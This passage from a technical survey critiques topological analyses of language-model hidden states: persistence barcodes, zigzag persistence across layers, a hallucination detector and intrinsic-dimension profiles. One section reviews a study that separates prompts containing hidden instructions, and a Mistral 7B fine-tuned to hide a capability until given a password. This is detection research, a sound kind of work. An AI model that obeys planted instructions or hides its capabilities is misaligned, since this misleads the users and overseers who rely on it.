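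*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* reports that in Mistral 7B, the barcode summaries of normal and adversarial inputs separated more clearly as the samples grew, but samples of 1,000 and 1,500 points gave almost the same separation. This supports the 4,096-point samples in its main experiments. It does not show that smaller samples, such as the 160 points Malhotra and colleagues use, are adequate in other studies.

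A few coordinates with extreme values can also dominate a Euclidean barcode. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 100. That coordinate accounts for 71% of the average squared distance, so the points mostly spread along a line and any loop in the other coordinates is hard to detect. If the extreme coordinate instead has the same value in every point, it doesn't affect Euclidean distances but shrinks cosine distances, as in the square.

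Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation keeps any single coordinate from dominating, but it gives coordinates that contain only noise the same weight as the others. HOLE also offers Mahalanobis distance, which additionally corrects for correlations between coordinates. Mahalanobis distance requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible without further assumptions when there are fewer points than coordinates. A simpler check is to remove the few most variable coordinates and see whether the result changes.

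### Null models for a point cloud

Random points also have barcodes, so a count of loops means little without a comparison. Malhotra and colleagues generated Gaussian clouds with the same number of points and dimensions as their data and equal spread in every direction. These clouds had about 238 H1 bars each, although a Gaussian distribution has no loops.

The H0 entropy of the Gaussian clouds was about 5.07. A cloud of 160 points has 159 finite H0 bars, so its entropy can be at most log 159, which is also about 5.07. The bars therefore had nearly equal lengths, as expected when all distances are similar. Malhotra and colleagues found entropies close to this value in fine-tuned models and concluded that H0 entropy alone is not informative enough.

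A null model with equal spread in every direction is easy to reject, because real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the data is a stricter comparison. Another option is to shuffle the values of each coordinate separately among the points. This keeps each coordinate's distribution, including any extreme values, but breaks the relationships between coordinates.

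Researchers can also compare a trained model with an untrained one that has the same architecture. Even with random weights, residual connections carry the similarity of repeated words from layer to layer. If both models show the same trend on the same texts, the trend comes from the architecture or the texts, not from what the trained model learned.

### Falling Betti numbers in small classifiers

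The idea that networks simplify the shape of their data layer by layer comes largely from Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim's *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020). They trained small non-transformer networks to separate two classes of points in two or three dimensions, and designed the classes to have known Betti numbers. In one dataset, one class consists of nine disks (β0 = 9) and the other is a larger disk with nine holes where the small disks fit (β0 = 1, β1 = 9). The second dataset contains nine pairs of interlocked rings, and the third contains nine sets of nested spheres and balls.

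The networks had four to ten layers of 6 to 50 neurons. Naitzat and colleagues trained them until they classified every training point correctly and misclassified only about 0.01% of new points. The researchers then followed each class through at least 30 trained networks per architecture. Each class nearly always ended as one piece without holes. In a smaller example with five disks and three neurons per layer, β0 fell from 5 to 4, then to 2, then to 1.

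Betti numbers fell faster with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, than with the hyperbolic tangent. Naitzat and colleagues explain that ReLU can map many points to the same place, whereas the hyperbolic tangent squeezes space without merging points and can change topology only through rounding errors. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) adds that narrow layers simplified the data faster than wide ones.

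Longer vectors are unlikely to explain the fall in Betti numbers, because Naitzat and colleagues measured distance along a neighbour graph. But they computed the Betti numbers at a single scale, which they chose using the known shape of the input. If a layer squashes a ring into a thin oval, the hole remains, but edges at that scale may cross the narrow gap, so the hole is not counted.

*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces the rapid fall on smaller versions of the three datasets, then compares it with a calculation that tracks only true changes in topology. The true changes are much more gradual, so early layers may twist the data in a way that makes holes seem to disappear before they actually do.

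Naitzat and colleagues could therefore check their method against known Betti numbers, but they studied only well-trained networks. Without untrained networks for comparison, it is unclear how much of the fall in Betti numbers comes from learning and how much from passing data through any stack of ReLU layers.

### Whether transformers follow the same pattern

A classifier with two classes can succeed by reducing each class to a cluster. This is less useful for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Transformers trained as classifiers are the closest test of whether transformers also form such clusters.

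Athreya and Rosen examined ViT-B/16, an image transformer fine-tuned to sort pictures into ten classes, along with a convolutional network and a BERT model fine-tuned to label names of people, places and organisations. They tested no generative models. HOLE uses only H0, so its clusters are the same as those of single-linkage clustering, a standard method that repeatedly merges the two closest groups.

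The image transformer experiment used 200 pictures, 20 from each class, and clustered them at each layer using the threshold that best matched the true classes. Homogeneity is the share of pictures that fall in the cluster containing the most pictures from their class. Up to the middle layers, there were about 199 clusters and homogeneity was about 0.05. Homogeneity rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11, the last layer, where 33 clusters remained.

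The fall from 199 to 33 does not measure a change in β0 at a fixed scale, because Athreya and Rosen choose each threshold by a score. The score gives a weight of 0.7 to purity, the share of pictures that match the majority class of their cluster, and 0.3 to homogeneity. Leaving every picture in its own cluster gives perfect purity and a score of 0.715, while merging all the pictures scores only 0.37. The count of 199 therefore means that no threshold grouped the classes better by this score, and the sudden fall may partly reflect a switch to a very different threshold.

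The rise in homogeneity is still good evidence that the classes form separate clusters late in this model. It does not show that earlier layers lack class information, because single-linkage clustering merges two groups as soon as one pair of points is close enough, even if a simple linear classifier could separate the groups.

Athreya and Rosen repeated the analysis with ten different samples of pictures and found nine or ten main clusters in the last layer each time. This checks for sampling variation, but the main text doesn't compare the results with untrained weights or random clouds. The variation is not negligible. In their comparison with a compressed version, the original model's homogeneity at layer 10 is 0.71 instead of 0.77, although both figures are averages over three samples. The 0.05 drop in homogeneity at layer 11 after compression could therefore be partly due to chance.

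*The Geometrical and Topological Signature of Transformers* (Khan, ICLR 2026) reports a different kind of simplification in two generative models, GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium. Khan treats each attention head as a random walk among tokens, which is possible because each row of attention weights sums to 1. The topological analysis uses distances derived from diffusion. H1 lifetimes shrink with depth, while a coarse H0 structure persists.

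Khan connects this to curvature, which compares the distance between two tokens with the distance between their rows of attention weights:

$$\kappa(i,j)=1-\frac{W_1(A_i,A_j)}{d(i,j)}$$

W₁ is the smallest average distance that weight must move to turn one row into the other. Positive curvature means the rows are closer together than the tokens, so the attention step brings the tokens closer together.

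An attention sink can produce this effect on its own. Suppose two tokens are a distance of 1 apart, both put 0.8 of their attention on the first token, and no two tokens are more than 2 apart. At most 0.2 of the weight has to move, over a distance of at most 2, so W₁ is at most 0.4 and the curvature is at least 0.6, even if the remaining attention is random. The useful null model would therefore keep each token's weight on the first token and randomise the rest. Khan's abstract describes a direct test of contraction on random distributions but mentions neither this null model nor untrained models. If contraction shortens all distances, H1 bars also shorten without any change of shape, so their length relative to the size of the cloud matters.

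The results for GPT-2 and the image transformer are both consistent with simplification, but they come from different measurements. Neither repeats the test by Naitzat and colleagues, which counts the components and loops of known classes at a fixed scale in every layer.

### Changes during fine-tuning

Malhotra and colleagues studied how the cloud at each layer changes during training. They fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B on conversations that demonstrated helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture of both. Phi-3-mini had already been trained to follow instructions, while the others had only been pretrained.

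At each checkpoint, they recorded the last-token hidden states of 250 prompts per test condition in five layers, and computed Euclidean barcodes for 64 random samples of 160 points. Most of the results come from the second-to-last of the five layers. To measure the speed of change, they used the Wasserstein distance between the H1 barcodes of successive checkpoints. This distance combines all the mismatches between paired bars, while the bottleneck distance uses only the largest.

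In training runs of 300 or 400 steps, the speed rose and then fell within the first 50. It peaked at around step 20 in Gemma and between steps 5 and 10 in the two larger models. To test this pattern, Malhotra and colleagues shuffled the order of the checkpoints and recalculated the share of movement in the first third. The real share was significantly higher than the shuffled share in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal. They also repeated the training of three of the models three times with different random seeds and found almost the same curves.

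The early burst therefore seems real, but detecting it does not require topology. The cloud's centre, total variance and mean pairwise distance also changed most at the start. These simpler measures returned to baseline soon afterwards, by about step 35 in Gemma, while the H1 speed remained higher. Malhotra and colleagues interpret this as continuing reorganisation that the simpler measures miss.

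Another possibility is that it reflects noise in many short bars. Even a random cloud of this size has more than 200 loops, and the Wasserstein distance adds up small shifts in all of them. Shuffling checkpoints tests when the changes occur but doesn't measure how fast short bars would change by chance. A better control would add random changes to the model's weights, matched in size to a late training step, and measure the resulting H1 speed.

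The evidence that different training goals produce different topologies is also weak. During the early burst, the three goals were statistically indistinguishable in all three models that had repeated runs (p-values from 0.92 to 0.998). The goals separate at the end of training, but there is only one run for each goal at that point, so Malhotra and colleagues could not test the separation by permuting whole runs. They report that the energy distance between goals is always positive, but energy distance cannot be negative. The clouds also moved in similar directions for all three goals and differed mainly in how far they moved.

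H0 entropy fell in the three pretrained models and rose in Phi-3-mini. Malhotra and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' starting points. Phi-3-mini is the only instruction-tuned model, but it also belongs to a different family, so comparing pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the same model would be more convincing.

### Adversarial inputs and the effect of depth

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* compares normal prompts with prompts that contain hidden instructions, using last-token clouds and Euclidean distance in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the differences in H1 barcodes for Llama 3 8B, calculated as the adversarial average minus the normal average.

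| Layer | Mean birth | Number of loops | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0005 | −87 | −0.17 |
| 8 | +0.06 | −80 | −0.12 |
| 16 | +0.32 | −18 | −0.02 |
| 24 | +0.99 | −80 | −0.16 |
| 32 | +18.34 | −192 | −0.33 |

The difference in birth between the two groups grows more than 30,000-fold from the first layer to the last. An effect that accumulates with depth could explain this growth, but so could longer vectors in later layers. The number of loops and their entropy do not depend on scale, and both differ least between the groups in the middle layer. The groups therefore do have different shapes in this model, but the difference does not increase steadily with depth.

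The mean H0 bar is longer for adversarial inputs, so what the paper calls "topological compression" does not bring the points closer together. The H0 bars are longer in all six models, but the change in loop count has no consistent direction in the 70-billion-parameter model and reverses in the last layer of Phi-3-mini. In Mistral 7B fine-tuned to hide a capability until it receives a password, the birth and death differences also change direction with depth.

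A classifier based on barcode summaries separated normal from adversarial inputs perfectly in every layer of Mistral 7B. The best linear method, applied directly to the hidden states, reached 99.5% in the first layer and 100% in the others. The comparison gives the barcodes an advantage, because each one describes 4,096 inputs while the linear methods classified one input at a time. Averaging 4,096 inputs would clearly show a difference between the groups of only a tenth of a standard deviation in one coordinate, which would be almost impossible to detect from a single input.

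The samples also overlap. Each group has 64, drawn from a pool of about 62,000 inputs, so an average input appears in about eight of them and can contribute to both training and test data. The study compares the two groups' layer barcodes with each other, but not with barcodes from untrained models or random point clouds. It uses random splits of normal inputs only to check a separate measure of local spread. Giving the linear classifier each sample's average hidden state, and using different inputs for training and testing, would show whether the barcodes add anything beyond that average.

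## Following holes from layer to layer

Computing a separate barcode for each layer shows how many loops that layer has and at what distances they appear and disappear, but not whether a loop at layer 10 is the same as one at layer 9.

Suppose the hidden states of four prompts form squares of the same size at layers 9 and 10. At layer 9, the sides are 12, 23, 34 and 14, where 12 is the edge between prompts 1 and 2. At layer 10, prompts 2 and 3 have swapped places, so the sides are 13, 23, 24 and 14. The two barcodes are identical and the bottleneck distance between them is zero, even though the loops run through the prompts in a different order.

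*Applications of Zigzag Persistence to Topological Data Analysis* (Tausz and Carlsson, 2011) discusses the same problem for repeated samples. If several samples from one dataset each contain a loop, a researcher wants to know whether the samples show the same loop or different ones. The researcher cannot tell by comparing bar lengths, because barcodes do not record which points each loop goes through.

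### Linking layers through what they share

Ordinary persistent homology can follow a loop because each complex in the filtration contains the previous one. The complexes of neighbouring layers are not nested, since some edges disappear between layers and others appear. Zigzag persistence solves this by placing the intersection of the two complexes between them:

$$K_1 \leftarrow K_1\cap K_2 \rightarrow K_2 \leftarrow K_2\cap K_3 \rightarrow K_3 \leftarrow \cdots$$

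Each arrow points from a complex to a larger one that contains it, so any loop in an intersection is also in both neighbouring layers. A hole survives from one layer to the next if some loop around it uses only shared edges and neither layer fills it in.

In the four-prompt example, the shared edges are 23 and 14. They do not touch, so the intersection contains no loop, and the zigzag barcode has two short bars, one for each layer.

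A hole can survive even if one of its edges disappears. Suppose layer 9 has a square with edges 12, 23, 34 and 41, and a fifth prompt joined to prompts 1 and 2, which makes a solid triangle. At layer 10, edge 12 is gone but every other edge remains. The edges present in both layers still form a loop, which goes from 1 to 2 through 5. At layer 9, this longer loop surrounds the same hole as the square, because the two differ only by the solid triangle. The barcode therefore has a single bar that covers both layers.

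The loops of each complex form a vector space of dimension β1, in which two loops count as equal if they differ only by filled triangles. The arrows become linear maps between these spaces. Carlsson and de Silva's *Zigzag Persistence* (2008) developed the theory of such sequences. Each sequence splits into intervals that cover unbroken runs of positions, and the list of these intervals, the barcode, is unique. The barcode shows how many holes survive from layer 9 to layer 20, but it does not single out one loop of prompts for each hole, because different choices of loops can give the same barcode.

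The intersections also produce bars that do not describe any layer of the model. In the four-prompt example, each layer is one connected piece, but the edges the layers share form two pieces. The H0 barcode therefore has one bar that covers all three positions and another that exists only at the intersection.

*Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026), which applies the method to a transformer for tabular data, removes such artifacts. Its model has 12 layers, so the zigzag has 23 positions (12 layers and 11 intersections). The paper converts each raw interval into an interval of actual layers before analysing the barcode.

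Neighbouring layers can also be linked through their union, as K₁ → K₁ ∪ K₂ ← K₂. In the example, the union contains all six edges among the four prompts and no solid triangles, so it has three independent loops. One H1 bar starts at layer 9 and ends at the union, one starts at the union and ends at layer 10, and one exists only at the union. No bar spans both layers, so again no loop survives from one to the other.

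Carlsson and de Silva prove that the two constructions always contain equivalent information. When unions replace intersections, bars that exist only at an in-between position move up one dimension, so the extra H0 bar at the intersection becomes the extra H1 bar at the union.

### Nearest neighbours and two descriptors

For hidden states, researchers must still decide which points to join at each layer. Gardinazzi and colleagues join each last-token point to its four nearest neighbours (k = 4) and take the clique complex of the graph. If all the vectors grow by the same factor from one layer to the next, their nearest neighbours don't change, so the complex doesn't either.

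One drawback of the method is that it examines each layer at only one value of k. Suppose 12 points lie evenly around a circle. If each is joined to its four nearest neighbours, they form a band of triangles around a hole. The hole remains with six neighbours, but with eight, some triangles stretch across the centre and fill it. When a hole disappears from one layer to the next, it may mean only that the points have become more evenly spread. A zigzag with fixed k records whether a hole is present but, unlike an ordinary barcode, not how wide it is.

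Gardinazzi and colleagues summarise the zigzag barcode with two descriptors. Births' relative frequency measures the rate at which new holes appear. If b_p(ℓ) is the number of holes of dimension p that first appear at layer ℓ, it is

$$B_p(\ell)=\frac{b_p(\ell)}{\sum_{m} b_p(m)}$$

Inter-layer persistence measures how well holes survive. Let N_p(ℓ) be the number of holes at layer ℓ, and N_p(ℓ, ℓ′) the number that exist at every layer from ℓ to ℓ′. The share that survives is

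$$P_p(\ell,\ell')=\frac{N_p(\ell,\ell')}{N_p(\ell)}$$

If layer 10 has 50 loops and 20 of them last until layer 15, then P₁(10, 15) = 0.4. Averaging over all layers ℓ′ gives one value for each layer:

$$\bar P_p(\ell)=\frac{\sum_{\ell'}|\ell-\ell'|^{\alpha}\,P_p(\ell,\ell')}{\sum_{\ell'}|\ell-\ell'|^{\alpha}}$$

With a weight exponent α of 0, all layers count equally. A larger exponent gives more weight to holes that survive over long distances.

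Both descriptors depend on a hole surviving without interruption. Suppose a loop exists in all 20 layers, but a slight shift of one point removes one of the loop's edges at layer 10. The 20-layer bar splits into bars of nine and ten layers, and the loop no longer counts towards survival from layer 1 to layer 20. The stability theorem for ordinary barcodes does not rule this out, because a tiny movement can swap a point's fourth and fifth nearest neighbours.

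Small changes in the links can also add up over several layers. If each link has a 95% chance of surviving from one layer to the next, independently of the others, the chance that all four sides of a square survive is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. After ten layers, it is about 0.13. Detours through solid triangles make the hole more likely to survive than these figures suggest, but inter-layer persistence still depends on how many neighbours the points keep.

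### Four phases or three

Gardinazzi and colleagues applied the descriptors to several models and datasets, and they emphasise how sensitive the results are to both. They propose four phases, in which rapid rearrangement near the input and output means many births and low inter-layer persistence, while stability in the middle means few births and high persistence.

In a later paper, *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) examined Llama-3.1, OSS-20B and Phi-4 using movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They found three phases in all three models: rapid change in the early layers, a stable middle and a reorganisation before the output. The period of smaller adjustments that followed the stable middle in the group's earlier account is no longer a separate phase.

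The newer models may lack this phase, or the two papers may have divided similar curves differently. One way to find out would be to fix a rule for locating the breaks in advance and apply it to the models from both papers. The agreement on an unstable beginning, a stable middle and an unstable end looks more convincing because it holds for models from three developers. But part of this pattern would appear even if every layer behaved alike.

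### How the ends of the network create a peak

The following calculation does not come from Gardinazzi and colleagues. Suppose a model has 33 sets of hidden states, one for the input and one for each of 32 layers. Suppose also that holes survive equally well everywhere, with a share of exp(−d/5) surviving over any distance of d layers. About 82% of holes then survive each step, close to the 81% for a square whose links each have a 95% chance of surviving. This imaginary model has no phases, but its average inter-layer persistence still varies with depth:

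| Position | α = 0 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (input) | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 17 (middle) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 33 (output) | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The middle layer is at most 16 steps from any other layer, while the first and last are 32 steps apart. The averages for the end layers therefore include more distant comparisons, in which few holes survive. With α = 0, the curve rises steeply, stays almost flat through the middle and falls steeply at the end. An observer could easily mistake this shape for three phases. With α = 2, the curve peaks more sharply, at about five times its height at the ends.

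A peak in the middle is therefore not evidence of a stable phase by itself. If survival is the same at every layer, the curve must be symmetric about the middle, so a lopsided curve is informative. A difference between two models of equal depth, or between two sets of prompts in the same model, is also informative. The abstract of the 2026 paper presents the stable middle as a finding and mentions no correction for the ends of the network.

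A simple alternative is to measure survival over the same number of layers each time, for example as the share of holes that survive the next five layers. In the imaginary model, this share is 0.37 throughout. If it still rose in the middle of a real model, the peak could not be due to the ends. The share cannot be calculated for the last five layers, but survival can be measured backwards from them instead.

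The relative frequency of births has a similar problem at the first layer, where every existing hole counts as new. In the imaginary model with a constant number of holes, 15% of all births occur at the first position and 2.7% at each of the others. The method can therefore produce an early spike in births. This effect cannot explain a late rise, so a late rise would be better evidence of reorganisation near the output than a late fall in average inter-layer persistence.

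### Shuffled prompts and other comparisons

Gardinazzi and colleagues also test shuffled prompts, which contain the same words in scrambled order. The ends of the network do not undermine this comparison, because the depth and the number of points are the same for both sets of prompts. If the curves for ordinary and shuffled prompts differ, the layers must be processing the two kinds of text differently.

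Shuffling changes more than grammar, however. If nearly all the original prompts end with a full stop and the shuffled ones end with random words, the two clouds of last tokens already differ at the first layer. Scrambled text is also rare in training data, so a difference may reflect unfamiliar input rather than the loss of syntax. Shuffling all but the last few tokens would remove the problem with the final token.

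Another possible comparison keeps the hidden states unchanged but randomly reassigns the prompts at each layer. This preserves each layer's barcode and removes only the continuity between layers. However, the test is too easy to pass. If 500 points have 1,500 links at each layer, two layers would share only about 18 links after random reassignment, so almost no hole would survive. Far more would survive in any real model, because residual connections carry each prompt's position forward.

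A stricter comparison would replace the changes made by each layer with random changes of the same size. If holes survived equally well in both cases, the distance the points move would be enough to explain their survival. If holes survived better in the real model's middle layers than under the random changes, the arrangement of the points there would still need explaining. Gardinazzi and colleagues also use inter-layer persistence to choose which layers to remove, which tests its practical value.

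### The twelve months

The months of the year are a useful test because they have a natural circular order. Using them as an example, Gardinazzi and colleagues find one loop that lasts from layer 5 to 14 and another from layer 21 to 32. With only 12 points, a researcher can check which months each loop passes through, which is impractical for a cloud of several hundred prompts.

Two layers can both arrange the months in a loop but in different orders. Suppose one layer places them around a circle in calendar order, and the next in the order January, July, February, August and so on. If each month is linked to its four nearest neighbours, each layer has exactly one loop. The links common to both layers form an open chain from July through December, then January through June, so the intersection has no loop. The zigzag correctly records two different holes, although the number of loops stays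 at one.

The method also tolerates small changes in order. If only January and February swap places, the two layers still share 22 of their 24 links, and the loop persists. A loop can therefore last for ten layers even if the months don't keep exactly the same order.

The gap between layers 14 and 21 is harder to interpret. The months may lose their circular arrangement and regain it later, or a wide ring may remain, interrupted by a few changed links. Ordinary barcodes at layers 15 to 20 would help distinguish these explanations, because a long H1 bar would show that the ring was still there at some distance threshold.

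The zigzag barcode cannot show whether the second loop is the return of the first, because each bar covers an unbroken run of layers and a hole that disappears and comes back gets a new bar. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) proposes running the zigzag across training checkpoints to describe how models acquire, forget and recover capabilities, and the same limitation applies there. To establish that a model has recovered the same structure, a researcher would also have to compare the points that make up the old and new holes. For the months, this means checking whether both loops pass through them in calendar order.

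### Zigzags of attention graphs

*HalluZig* applies zigzag persistence to attention maps to detect hallucinations. It averages the attention maps of all heads in each layer, keeps the strongest 10% of the weights as edges, and links neighbouring layers through the union of their graphs. It leaves triangles unfilled, and it uses only the H1 bars because the set of tokens is the same at every layer. It drops bars shorter than five layers as noise. Averaging gives each layer a single graph, but it can hide an unusual pattern in one head, as the paper acknowledges.

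Once the edges have been chosen, the attention weights don't affect the zigzag barcode, which depends only on which edges are present. The paper still assigns each edge in the union the larger of its two weights.

Because the triangles are unfilled, a loop cannot be rerouted around a missing edge, so it survives from layer i to layer j only if all its edges do. The number of surviving loops is therefore β1 of the graph formed by the edges present in every layer from i to j.

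HalluZig's H1 barcode therefore depends entirely on how many edges persist and how they connect the tokens.

An attention sink simplifies the count further. If every token stays linked to the first one from layer i to layer j, each lasting edge between two other tokens adds exactly one loop, as in the plain graph of a single layer. A long H1 bar then means one pair of tokens stayed linked for many layers, so counting such pairs would give the same information.

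The paper suggests that lasting loops may represent the consolidation of a concept, while hallucinations may produce many short-lived loops that reflect circular reasoning. The second interpretation cannot be literally true, because the causal mask rules out circular attention among tokens. The filter also removes the shortest loops before classification. In the paper's tuning runs with persistence images, performance was almost the same whether the filter removed bars shorter than five layers or all bars shorter than 11. The long bars alone evidently contain the useful information, which gives little support to the idea that many brief loops reveal a hallucination.

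### How well HalluZig detects hallucinations

HalluZig turns the barcode into numbers in three ways: a 32-by-32 persistence image, a Betti curve sampled at 32 points across the model's depth, and the entropy of the bar lengths. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then labels the text.

Humans labelled the generated Wikipedia-style passages in FAVA and the document summaries in RAGTruth. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the answers to general questions in the other two datasets, TruthfulQA and NQ-Open.

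The table shows results for persistence images, the most successful of the three. Scores are AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a hallucinated text a higher score than a correct one, so guessing gives 50%. The paper's main tables report the best of several runs, and its appendix gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs. The last column gives the score of the best baseline that uses attention maps.

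| Dataset and model | Best run | Mean of five runs | Best attention baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7b | 82.1 | 78.7 ± 3.4 | 72.3 |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8b | 82.6 | 78.9 ± 2.7 | 68.2 |
| FAVA, Vicuna-7b | 83.3 | 79.2 ± 3.4 | 71.7 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8b | 73.3 | 65.9 ± 4.1 | 58.9 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3b | 64.1 | 62.1 ± 2.3 | 58.1 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8b | 73.0 | 68.3 ± 2.6 | 74.8 |
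| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3b | 71.2 | 67.3 ± 2.2 | 69.4 |

On average, HalluZig does better than the baselines on FAVA and TruthfulQA but worse on NQ-Open. On RAGTruth, persistence images score 73 to 74, compared with 54 to 60 for the baseline. Persistence entropy scores only 51 to 53 on RAGTruth, barely better than guessing, although the paper describes all three summaries as competitive.

The test sets are small. The FAVA accuracies are all multiples of 1/92, which suggests a test set of 92 passages. At that size, an AUROC near 80 has a standard error of about 4.5 points. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini sorted one model's answers into groups of 711, 91 and 15. A test set with a fifth of these answers would have only about 18 from the group of 91, so the advantage on TruthfulQA is uncertain.

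The FAVA comparison also favours HalluZig because its random forest learns from labelled examples, while the baseline, LLM-Check's attention score, uses no labels. In addition, the baseline scores come from the original LLM-Check study and not from a new run on the same test passages. The two test sets seem to have different proportions of hallucinations. Some baselines in that study give only yes-or-no answers, and their accuracy equals their AUROC, as it would on a balanced test set. In HalluZig's test set, about 60% of the passages contain hallucinations. This hardly matters for AUROC, but it makes the accuracies and F1 scores of the two studies hard to compare. (F1 combines the share of hallucinations a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

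### Text length and the role of the model

The paper doesn't compare HalluZig with a classifier that uses only text length, and length could explain some of the results. The number of loops grows rapidly with length because the method keeps a fixed share of the weights. If it keeps 10% of the token pairs and the graph is connected, a text of 100 tokens has 495 edges and 396 loops at each layer, while a text of 200 tokens has 1,990 edges and 1,791 loops. Persistence images and Betti curves add up all the bars, so they reflect this difference.

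Longer texts are also more likely to contain an error. RAGTruth's labels mark individual spans, and HalluZig counts a summary as hallucinated if it has at least one marked span. If each sentence had a 10% chance of containing an error, 41% of five-sentence summaries and 65% of ten-sentence summaries would count as hallucinated. Comparing texts of equal length would show how much of HalluZig's performance does not depend on length.

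The paper aims to examine how a model arrives at its answer, but on RAGTruth it also tests models that only read summaries written by another model. Llama-2-7b, which wrote the summaries, gives an AUROC of 73.4, and the substitute Mistral-7b gives 74.5. The detector therefore does not need access to the original model, which is useful in practice. But features from a substitute describe how it reads a flawed text, which may have little to do with how the original model produced the flaw.

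Results on transfer between models fit the same explanation. A classifier trained on features from Vicuna-7b beats the attention score by three points when tested on Llama-3-8b, and one trained on Llama-3-8b beats it by seven points on Vicuna-7b. The paper suggests that different models may have similar topological dynamics when they hallucinate. However, FAVA's human labels were made for fixed passages, so both models read the same texts, and any effect of length or wording would carry over.

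The paper also tests whether the zigzag improves on separate barcodes for each layer. A classifier trained on the separate barcodes had an F1 score about 13 points lower, which is the most direct evidence that continuity between layers matters. The comparison would be more informative with a baseline that counts the edges neighbouring layers share, since this also measures continuity but doesn't involve loops.

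Finally, the paper computes the features from only part of the network. On FAVA, the first 70% of the layers give more than 98% of the final F1 score with both Llama-3-8b and Vicuna-7b. The paper concludes that signs of hallucination form in the middle layers. But F1 exaggerates how much can be detected from those layers. If 56 of the 92 test passages are hallucinated, as the reported detection rates suggest, labelling every passage as hallucinated gives an F1 score of 75.7, already more than 90% of the final score. AUROC is 50 for a classifier with no information, so plotting it against depth would show more clearly where the signal appears.

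## Topological phases compared with geometric measures and layer removal

Zigzag persistence suggests that a language model rearranges prompts quickly in its early layers, keeps their neighbours fairly stable for much of its depth, and rearranges them again near the output. Other researchers have divided a model's depth into phases without counting loops or components, sometimes for the same models. If their phases begin and end at the same layers, topology may only be a more laborious way to find them.

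### Measuring intrinsic dimension

A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because it varies locally in only two directions.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density is even around the point, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. In d dimensions, a ball x times narrower has a share x⁻ᵈ of the volume. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds x with probability x⁻ᵈ. For n points, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the maximum-likelihood estimate as

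$$\hat d=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mu_i}$$

Half of the points have a ratio above 1.41 in two dimensions, but in 20 dimensions the halfway mark falls to 1.035 because the two neighbours are almost equally far away. Unlike Euclidean bar lengths, the estimate doesn't change if all the vectors grow by the same factor.

Noise matters more because it can easily change the order and distances of very close neighbours, and it usually raises the estimate. One remedy is to thin out the sample so that neighbours are farther apart. Another is to compare the distances to the k-th and 2k-th neighbours, choosing a k at which the estimate is stable.

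### Dimension profiles from 2023 and 2024

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied TwoNN to protein models (ESM-2) and image models (Image GPT). They averaged the hidden states of each protein or image into one point per layer. In the protein models, the dimension reaches 20 to 32 in the first third of the layers, with higher peaks in larger models. It then falls to between 5 and 7, stays there for more than half of the network, and rises again near the output. In the image models, it peaks at 25 to 32 and falls to about 22 at 40% of the depth. The two larger image models have a second, lower peak near the end.

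Valeriani and colleagues also measured neighbourhood overlap, the average share of a point's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to another. In the first 40% of the protein models' layers, points keep only about half of their neighbours at each step. In the plateau that follows, they keep over 90% in the larger models, and in the final layers the neighbourhoods again change substantially. Counting shared neighbours thus shows the same sequence in protein models that the zigzag studies report for language models.

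*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studies five language models with 32 layers each. Three of them, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, also appear in the 2024 zigzag study. Each point cloud has 10,000 points, and each point represents the last token of a 20-token sequence. In four of the models, a high-dimensional phase starts at layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23.

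The end of the peak is defined as the nearest inflection point after the maximum. For shuffled text, the dimension stays low in every layer. Untrained models have no peak, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

Models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better (rank correlation of 0.65 between peak onset and prediction error, p = 0.01). However, the 15 data points come from five models tested on three collections of text, so they are not independent.

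The 2023 and 2024 studies located meaning at different depths. Valeriani and colleagues found that images of the same class lie closest together after the peak, where the dimension is low, and that the same is true of related proteins. A preliminary test on Llama 2 70B gave a similar result for the sentiment of movie reviews, at 30% of the model's depth. Cheng and colleagues found that probes for syntax and meaning are most accurate during the peak. They attribute part of the difference to method. A trained probe can use any combination of coordinates, whereas a nearest-neighbour test works only if members of the same class are already close together. Probes could therefore detect meaning during the peak, before it becomes the main influence on distances in later layers.

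### Newer profiles

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms a peak between the input and the output but puts it at different depths. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports a peak in the middle layers of all six models it examines. It calls the profile an "hourglass", although an hourglass is narrowest in the middle. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds a rise through the shallow layers, a peak in the middle-to-deep layers and a gradual decline towards the output. This profile is already visible in early training checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model.

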